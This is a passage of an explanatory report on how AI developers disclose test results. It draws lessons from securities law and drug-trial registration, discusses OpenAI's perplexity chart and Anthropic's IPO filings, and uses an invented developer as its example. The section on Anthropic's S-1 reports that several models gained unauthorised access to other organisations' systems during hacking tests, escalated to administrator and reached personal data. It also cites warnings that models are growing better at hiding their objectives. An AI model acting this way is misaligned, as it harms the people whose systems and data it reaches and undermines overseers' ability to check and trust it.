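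Verrecchia's model also predicts that a company will publish once its result is good enough to justify the cost, and the timing of OpenAI's perplexity chart fits that prediction. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI published the chart after that improvement. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In 2025 people were arguing about whether pretraining had stopped producing gains, and a chart published then would have helped those who thought it had.

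But Pachocki's explanation fits the same dates. If models have started to improve much faster, limits on them have become more urgent, and the chart is the natural evidence for that. We can't tell from the timing which motive mattered more. We might be able to tell from internal emails from 2025, if they showed that somebody had proposed publishing the flat curve and why others refused.

OpenAI may also gain from the rules it proposes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in a follow-up that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They also said that OpenAI's pause in training in September had come "at a real competitive cost". A company that has already slowed down has an interest in making its competitors slow down too, though that doesn't make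 the proposal a bad one.

OpenAI did well at sharing its bare conclusions, publishing scores even for a model it had not released. It kept back more sensitive facts, such as how much computing power it took to train each model, which Raschka would have liked to see. But OpenAI already had the results when it chose the measure, the test text and the date. The chart uses what OpenAI calls its current main evaluation dataset, and Mowshowitz notes that the company admits the dataset is small. Toby Ord, a researcher he cites, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

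Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. This may not hold for OpenAI's models, but if it does, the company could publish all its perplexity scores and still leave readers unaware of about half of its progress.

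Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Their silence is weak evidence against them, because he made his appeal only eight days after OpenAI's post and because scores from different companies are hard to compare when their models divide text into tokens differently and are trained on different data. In the simple theory, the silence would count for more, since everyone knows they have the numbers. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, although Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific alternative.

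A low perplexity score impresses investors today, but if developers adopted a limit based on perplexity, a low score would bring restrictions. A developer close to the limit would then gain by choosing test text that made its model look worse, though a common dataset would prevent this. OpenAI has made its own future omissions easier to interpret, because if its next model comes out without a score on the chart, readers will know that the score exists and that OpenAI decided not to publish it.

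## How does securities law treat selective disclosure?

OpenAI chose to publish its perplexity scores. Companies that sell shares in the United States have less freedom, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, has rules about what they tell investors. In securities law, "selective disclosure" can refer to two different wrongs. One is when a company tells favoured investors something before it tells everyone else. The other is when it tells everyone a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Most complaints about AI developers are about something like a half-truth.

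### Telling some investors first

In the 1990s, companies often gave an early look at their results to stock analysts and large shareholders, who could trade before the public knew. The SEC adopted Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", in August 2000 to stop this. It applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC. These include nearly all American companies with listed shares, but not most private or foreign companies. The rule covers disclosures by senior officials, or by staff who regularly speak to investors, to market professionals or to shareholders who are likely to trade on the news.

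If the official knows that the information is important and not yet public, or recklessly ignores this, the company must publish it at the same time as the official discloses it. If the disclosure was an honest mistake, the company must publish within 24 hours of a senior official discovering the problem, or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is publicly traded. Its finance chief tells a hedge fund that the next model is failing its coding tests, wrongly believing that the results are already public. If she discovers her mistake on a Friday afternoon, Larkfield has until the market opens on Monday to publish the results.

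Regulation FD does not apply to disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers and bankers, or to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret. It also exempts most communications about a registered share offering. Disclosures to customers, journalists and government officials are generally outside the rule. A listed developer therefore can't use it as an excuse not to show a dangerous result to a government institute or to an outside tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

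Regulation FD does little to help a reader learn about Larkfield's virus trial, because a company that withholds a result from every investor has treated them all equally.

### When a true statement misleads

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, bans fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It forbids misstating a material fact, or leaving one out if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. An investor who sues must show, among other things, that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that the deception caused a loss.

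In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, an article in the law and technology journal WJLTA, argues that this materiality test is broad enough to cover the risks of frontier AI companies, such as their dependence on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

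*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the materiality standard to Rule 10b-5 and to events that may never happen. Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks, when in fact it was. The Court told judges to weigh the probability of such an event against its magnitude for the company. Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, is worth $50 billion, and an unpublished test result means there is a 5 per cent chance that a government will block its next model, at a cost of $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 2 per cent of the company's value. If Larkfield were a division of a company worth $2 trillion, the same expected loss would be 0.05 per cent. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, but the same test result is more likely to be material for a small company than for a large one.

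Three later cases set limits that matter for AI. Matrixx, a drug company, predicted strong sales growth after it had received reports that some users of its cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that investors could sue over the company's failure to disclose the reports, even though there were too few to be statistically significant. It added that such reports are not automatically material, so judges must consider their source, content and context.

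Suppose Larkfield tells investors it has found no sign that its model helps novices with biological weapons. In its only trial, of eight students, those who used the model did better, though chance could easily explain the gap. After *Matrixx*, Larkfield couldn't defend its statement solely by arguing that the gap wasn't statistically significant.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had written in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

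This is the most relevant case for system cards, which are full of judgements. If Larkfield writes "we believe that our model cannot replace our researchers", an investor will assume that someone checked. The statement could mislead if nobody did, or if the only check was a staff survey in which half of the respondents disagreed. One engineer's dissent would not by itself make it misleading, because investors know that experts seldom agree on everything.

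In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Macquarie had not told investors that a coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel threatened its oil-storage business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the half-truth part of Rule 10b-5, even if another SEC rule required the company to speak. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

So if Larkfield says nothing to investors about biology, it can keep quiet about the virus trial without breaking that part of the rule. But if it writes that its biology tests "gave no reason to delay the launch", leaving out the trial may make that statement a half-truth. A cautious lawyer might conclude that Larkfield should say less about its tests. Even after the ruling, the SEC can act against a company that omits information SEC rules require, and investors can sue if such information is missing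 from the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

### Adjusted profits and adjusted scores

Securities law addresses a problem almost identical to benchmark choice. Companies often publish an "adjusted" profit that excludes costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, Regulation G has required them to also publish the closest standard accounting figure and a reconciliation, which is a calculation that leads from one figure to the other. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, which covers SEC filings and most earnings announcements, requires the standard figure to be at least as prominent. SEC staff have warned that a company may also mislead if it excludes one-off costs but keeps one-off gains, or changes its method between periods without saying so.

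Anthropic's adjusted and standard operating results for the third quarter of 2026 differ widely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a Bloomberg report of an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent on revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard figure, filed on 2 November, was an operating loss of $567 million. That loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. If the adjusted margin leaves them out, they explain most of the gap. Both figures may be right, and a reader needs the reconciliation to see why they differ.

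Larkfield's best coding score was 74. Under an equivalent rule, it would have to publish its score from a standard setup beside it, say 64, and show that repeated attempts added five points, a better scaffold three, and removing some tasks two. Customers could then see how much of the result came from Larkfield's testing choices.

But accountants have a common standard, a body that maintains it and auditors who check the figures, while most AI benchmarks have no equivalent. Reconciling scores would also be less exact, because repeated attempts may raise a score more with one scaffold than with another. And the rule applies only once a company publishes a measure of its own, so it would cover a flattering coding score but wouldn't make Larkfield disclose a virus trial it never mentions. Drug regulators tackled that problem by making companies register trials in advance.

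### Private shares and public parents

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), a law firm's practice note, the SEC applies the ordinary rules on materiality and fraud, and is mainly concerned about "AI washing", or overstating what a company's AI can do. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended guidance asking companies to define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report its material effects on the business. The guidance would not have required companies to publish test results. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, and two other commissioners were sceptical of the recommendation, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026).

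Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers did it by hand. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the SEC's AI cases as old principles applied to a new industry. The same principles cover what OpenAI tells investors in a private funding round. The documents given to those investors usually aren't public, though, so outsiders can't compare them with the system cards.

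Public companies own all or part of several developers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that SpaceX owns xAI and went public in June 2026. These companies file annual and quarterly reports, but their size makes a single model's results less likely to be material. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, the year before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a safety report. A shareholder would struggle to show that a three-week wait for the model card changed the value of the shares.

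Alphabet nevertheless paid $350 million in 2024 to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its silence about a technical problem. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors, the section that warns investors what could go wrong, had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a warning that something might happen can mislead when it has already happened. An AI developer would face the same problem if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test environment after one had done so.

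Shareholders are suing over AI more often. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) counts seven such suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) defines these suits to include those over exaggerated abilities and those over undisclosed risks. Still, because the SEC focuses on AI washing, a developer has more to fear from exaggerating in its sales claims than from understating a hazard. Public companies could also report less often, since the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let them report every six months instead of every three, according to Thompson Hine's *Securities Quarterly Update Summer 2026* (2026).

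### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and made a version public on 26 October. Buyers of the shares can sue over false or misleading statements in this document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law that normally protects honest forecasts also does not cover those made in an initial public offering. A developer therefore has more reason to be careful in a registration statement than in a system card.

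The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to about 94 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that models are getting better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

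Mills calls the document unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", because it treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters and mentions extinction only briefly. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a filing can list every risk without making clear which ones the company takes most seriously.

The passage most relevant to capability assessments concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Under the company's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with an AI system, Zinner (2026) compared versions of the passage and found that Anthropic had changed it twice in 15 days.

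| Filing | Recognising an acceleration | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | "May not identify" one until after it has occurred | No warning that Anthropic was about to meet it |
| 2 November | Had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | "May imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | Same admission | Has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The change in the middle column replaces a description of a hypothetical risk with an admission that it had already happened, a kind of disclosure the Google+ ruling encourages. It is unknown whether SEC staff asked for the change. Their letters to a company normally become public some weeks after the review ends, so the reason may become known then.

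Anthropic based its determination of 10 November on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had disclosed it to everyone at once in a public SEC filing, the second amendment to a prospectus, but people who follow AI safety don't usually look there for news.

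Anthropic may have changed the text because of securities law, outside pressure, new internal data or all three. It was nine days from its first day of trading and legally responsible for every line of the disclosure. METR had also published its own investigation on 5 November, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported from it that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence.

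METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the unredacted version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" is accurate, but it also covers a factor of 1.2, which would give readers a very different picture of the company. An investor who called this a half-truth would still have to prove that the difference was material and that Anthropic had been at least reckless. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

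The November filing doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. *Omnicare* doesn't require a company to publish all the evidence for an opinion. The missing forecasts would be a legal problem only if they conflicted with the determination, and there is no public sign that they do.

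Critics also accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, because the accounts in its October filing stopped at the end of June. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts to the required standard. He expected the results in the next amendment, and they appeared there a week later, including an operating loss. SEC rules on the age of accounts would have let Anthropic rely on the June figures only until about 11 November, while system cards have no such time limit.

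### Danger that doesn't move the share price

These rules all exist to protect investors. Suppose Larkfield's hidden virus trial implies a one in 1,000 chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but even if the attack destroyed the company, its shareholders' expected loss would be $50 million, or 0.1 per cent of its $50 billion value. A court that weighed probability against magnitude for the company could reasonably find the trial immaterial. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and other people bear the rest of the harm. Anthropic warns in a filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

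Some dangerous abilities may raise the share price. Mowshowitz interprets AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, although the company also describes it as a way to lose control of its own processes. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Investors had many reasons to buy, so the price is not certain evidence of how they reacted to the news of the threshold. But 94 pages of warnings did not prevent a very successful share sale.

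The people at risk can't enforce these rules. Only someone who bought or sold the securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, so a hospital that lost its records to an AI agent would have to sue under some other law. (California's suit against OpenAI doesn't depend on investors' losses.) Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty.

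*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the existing disclosure system. It calls for guidance on which AI information is material, a duty to report AI incidents on Form 8-K (the form companies use for important news between regular reports), and an end to exemptions that let large private firms avoid public reporting. These changes would cover more developers and speed up reporting. But the proposal deliberately focuses on material effects instead of "abstract capabilities", so a company could still withhold an alarming test result that had not yet affected its business.

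## How did drug regulation deal with unpublished trials?

Securities law mostly lets a company stay silent about a test it has never mentioned. Medicine had the same problem with clinical trials, which compare a treatment with a placebo (a dummy pill) or another treatment. Sponsors, the companies and universities that run trials, published many successes and left many failures unpublished. Journals, lawmakers and regulators have been trying to fix this since about 2005, and researchers have measured how well their efforts have worked.

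### What the journals left out

Outsiders can measure the gaps in a published record only by comparing it with a fuller one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a medicine, has a fuller record for antidepressants. A company that wants approval must register its trials with the agency and state its methods in advance. After the trials, it submits the results and raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis.

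*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about the same trials. Journals had published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94 per cent) looked positive in print. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) positive.

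| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's view, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the main measure named in the trial plan. Each article highlighted a different, favourable measure. Nine articles left out the planned measure, and two gave it less prominence.

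Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes. They divided the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients' scores vary. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If the standard deviation on a depression scale is 8 points, the drugs' advantage over placebo is about 2.5 points in the FDA's files and 3.3 in the journals. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's files, so leaving out trials exaggerated a real benefit.

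Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trials went unpublished because sponsors had failed to submit papers, editors had rejected them, or both. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so editors had no obvious reason to reject them for being too small.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored Study 329 to test the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil in the United States) in depressed adolescents. The 275 participants took paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. Paroxetine did not significantly outperform the placebo on either of the two main measures in the study's plan. The 2001 paper nevertheless called it effective and generally well tolerated.

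In a 2008 paper, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield reconstructed the analysis from company documents released in litigation. They reported that paroxetine had also failed on all six planned secondary measures, that the company had tested at least 19 more, and that the drug had succeeded on four of the 27. If a useless drug is tested on 27 independent measures, the chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 per cent. Measures of depression aren't independent, since a patient who sleeps better may also feel less sad, so the true chance is lower. But readers still can't judge the four successes without knowing that there were 27 measures.

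According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critical commentary on ghostwriting in medicine, a communications company drafted the paper from a summary of the sponsor's report, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA had not approved.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud. He alleged that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, giving the false impression that paroxetine was safe and effective for depressed children. GlaxoSmithKline called the charges unfounded. It settled that August, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trial results online. The payment was small for a company of its size, but the posted results were useful to researchers. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety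 and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) relied on them to study the drug using data from both published and unpublished trials.

In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed Study 329 in the BMJ, following the trial's original plan. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. They also examined the case report forms, the records kept on each patient, for 34 per cent of the participants. As *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts, they concluded that the original analysis had classed some suicidal events under milder headings such as "mood lability". They judged that the trial had not shown paroxetine to be effective or safe.

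A public plan would have let readers spot the change of measures in 2001, but not the mislabelled events, because a table of side effects lists events only under the labels they were given.

### Four remedies

Journal editors acted first. The US government had opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling participants. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* dates the requirement itself to 2005. The registration rate rose by 73 per cent within five months that year.

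Registration makes it harder to hide that a trial exists or to change its main outcome measure unnoticed. But the editors couldn't force anyone to publish a result, and their rule couldn't deter a company that planned to keep a trial out of the journals anyway.

Congress dealt with missing trial results in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, which is roughly the day researchers collect the last data on the main measure. At first, sponsors had to post results only for products that the FDA had approved, so a company could abandon a failed drug after its trials without posting their results.

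A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the reporting duty to unapproved products. It also required sponsors to post the full protocol and statistical analysis plan, so readers can compare the analysis with what the researchers intended. In February 2020 a federal court extended the law to older trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the ruling as covering trials from 2007 to 2017.

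The law still exempts most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists observational studies, behavioural studies and phase 1 trials, usually the first small tests of a drug in people, among the exempt categories. The 30 British universities had 1,468 trials without posted results more than 395 days after completion, and the American law covered only four of those trials.

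The FDA had access to protocols and raw data before these public rules existed. That access protects its approval decisions even if the journals are misleading. It helps doctors less, since they seldom read the agency's reviews, and it gave the families in Study 329 little protection because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 15 trials that the FDA had judged not to be positive, seven (47 per cent) were published in agreement with that judgment, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. (The older figure is 4 of 37 trials, where the 2008 paper counted 3 of 36.) Six of the newer trials were never published. The other two appeared only in a single article, which reported a positive result from two failed trials after pooling them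 and handling dropouts by a method other than the planned one.

The exaggeration in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that test is lenient because the agency approves the doses that did well in trials. They credit the new rules with a major role but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway, and four drugs are too few to separate the causes.

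### Who complies?

In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the trials, and for 64 per cent in total. The median wait was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, and compliance was not improving. The researchers blamed a lack of enforcement.

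The newest official figure is slightly better. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were very likely covered, so sponsors had reported about 70 per cent. The two counts use different methods, so the improvement since 2020 may not be real. Delays also remain common for drugs that reach the market. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average. For clinical trials, the average was 841 days in 2016 and 1,226 in 2020. Some of that delay is legal, since a company seeking approval can apply for more time.

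Sponsors post results much more often when approval is at stake. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examines trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements and for all 41 that came under them. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or appeared with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, only one of six did. That later sample is small, and Turner and colleagues warn that studies of this type look only at "pivotal" trials, a label that companies and regulators often attach after a trial has succeeded. Still, the 100 per cent posting rate is far above the 64 per cent for covered trials in general.

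The FDA has made almost no use of fines. The law sets a maximum of $10,000 for each day of delay, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* gives the current maximum as $15,107. At that rate, one trial posted a year late could cost its sponsor $5.5 million. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found no sign on the agency's website of any such fine in the past five years. By late 2021, the FDA could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines.

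Before fining anyone, the FDA sends a warning called a pre-notice and then, if the sponsor does nothing, a formal notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no penalties for any of the eight. On 30 March 2026 the agency took the milder step of sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The FDA's letter to Duchesnay concerns a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents and refers to "potential noncompliance", so it appears to be a pre-notice.

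Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when the reminders went out, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who work in this field, think concealment explains only a limited number of cases. They more often see missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion about who is responsible, and sponsors that no longer exist.

DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors had about three times the odds of complying that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had, and that sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. This suggests that commercial secrecy was not the main cause of non-compliance, since companies would then have done worse than universities. But carelessness can distort the record too, because a busy researcher may find it easier to forget a disappointing trial than a successful one.

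European regulators are trying to improve trial reporting with reminders and public statistics. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, writes for a campaign group that had publicised a study finding that half of European drug trials broke the EU's transparency law. The European Medicines Agency has since begun publishing the share of due trial results that are missing, which it puts below 10 per cent. Both figures could be right, because a late or incomplete report can break the law without being missing. Bruckner praises the agency for publishing a share instead of a count of posted results, since a count can rise while compliance falls. He also notes that regulators don't seem to check whether uploaded documents contain everything the law requires, and that some lack basic outcome data.

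### Comparing papers with their plans

Posting a result on time doesn't prevent outcome switching. Preregistration should expose an undisclosed change of measure, but someone has to compare the paper with the plan. In late 2015 the COMPare project at Oxford did this for all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, who ran the project, published their findings in 2019. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals printed 23 of its letters. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid undisclosed changes.

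Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, disputed the method. They argued that register entries can be vague or out of date and that researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome. These are fair points about individual trials, but COMPare accepted changes that a paper disclosed, and having a good reason to change an outcome does not justify hiding the change. Even at the best journals, editors had evidently not been checking papers against the trials' plans.

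Studies without a profit motive can also depart from their planned analyses. The US government funded STAR*D, the most influential study of what to try when a first antidepressant fails. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Restoring STAR*D* that the study's major publications deviated from the planned analysis, and that earlier reanalyses found lower remission rates than the publications had reported. Outsiders could establish this because they had both the plan and the patients' data.

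Turner and colleagues recommend going further and adopting Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's question and methods and provisionally accepts the paper before the study begins. This prevents both researchers and editors from basing the decision to publish on the results. More than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### What carries over to AI

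Some AI tests closely resemble clinical trials. When Larkfield, the invented developer, tests whether its model helps students grow a virus, it needs participants, a comparison group, a main measure and weeks of work. It could register the trial before enrolling any students and put the dangerous details in a confidential part of the entry. Outsiders would then know that the trial existed even if Larkfield never published it. Preregistration would also work with almost no changes, as would an outside journal's promise to publish the trial whatever the result.

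Automated benchmarks are harder to register than drug trials. A developer can run hundreds of them on every snapshot of a model, and a public entry for each run would make the important ones hard to find. Larkfield could also run a hacking test in secret, see the score, and only then register the test and repeat it. A drug sponsor can't easily do this, because hospitals, ethics committees and patients know when a trial began. A plan for a benchmark is therefore much less useful unless the developer files it before the model exists or an outsider controls the test.

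A standing plan would avoid part of this difficulty. Before training a model, Larkfield could commit to a fixed set of tests, a number of attempts, and a rule for choosing which snapshot counts. It would use the same plan for each release and explain any departure. The plan could also state concretely what result would overturn the company's conclusion. The model reports that Reed and colleagues graded had not done this.

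The model will change during testing, which may make parts of the plan obsolete. Drug researchers also amend their protocols when circumstances change. The safeguard is to date each amendment and let readers see it. This works equally well for software, though an AI developer will need more amendments.

The 12-month deadline in drug law does not suit AI models. Paroxetine was the same drug in 2015 as in 2001, so the reanalysis of Study 329 was still useful to doctors 14 years later. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its successor in September and the next version in November. Under a 12-month deadline, results for Fable 5 could have come out after two newer models had replaced it. The reports on Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would all have met that deadline. For AI, the deadline has to depend on when people, including the developer's own staff, start using the model.

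The journal editors' rule would work only for flattering results, which developers want published. A leaderboard or a large customer could refuse scores from tests that the developer had not registered, much as the journals refused papers on unregistered trials. But a developer could still leave a virus trial out of a system card, because that requires no one's permission.

Drug regulators' strongest power is withholding approval, but AI developers can generally release a model without approval. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on fines, which the FDA has hardly used. Registering assessments would still help a little. The FDA can say that 29.6 per cent of results are missing only because it has a list of the trials, and nobody can calculate the same figure for AI developers without a similar list of their assessments.

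Drug approval also discourages weak trials, which AI hazard testing does not. A company that wants to sell an antidepressant must show that the drug works, so a small or careless trial usually hurts the company. An AI developer testing for hazards benefits from finding nothing. Suppose Larkfield's model raises the students' success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. With ten students in each group, a standard significance test would usually miss the difference, and with 100 in each group it would almost always detect it. Larkfield could register the smaller trial, follow its plan exactly, publish on time and truthfully report no significant effect. Registration would at least let critics object to the size of the trial before it began.

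AI hazards are more like drug side effects than drug benefits, because in both cases the developer prefers to find nothing. There is also less evidence that the reporting of side effects has improved. Turner and colleagues' follow-up measured only how well journals reported benefits, and they note that their earlier work found reports of serious side effects often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information. In Study 329, researchers needed the original patient records to find the mislabelled events. The equivalent for an AI test is the full transcript of what the model did, which a summary score can't replace.

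## What must AI developers report today?

California and the European Union now have reporting duties in force for AI developers, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The US federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements. Neither the California nor the EU duty was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, so people argued over the wording of voluntary promises. The new rules don't require developers to register their tests in advance, as drug sponsors must register their trials, so developers keep some choice about which results to report.

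### California's SB 53

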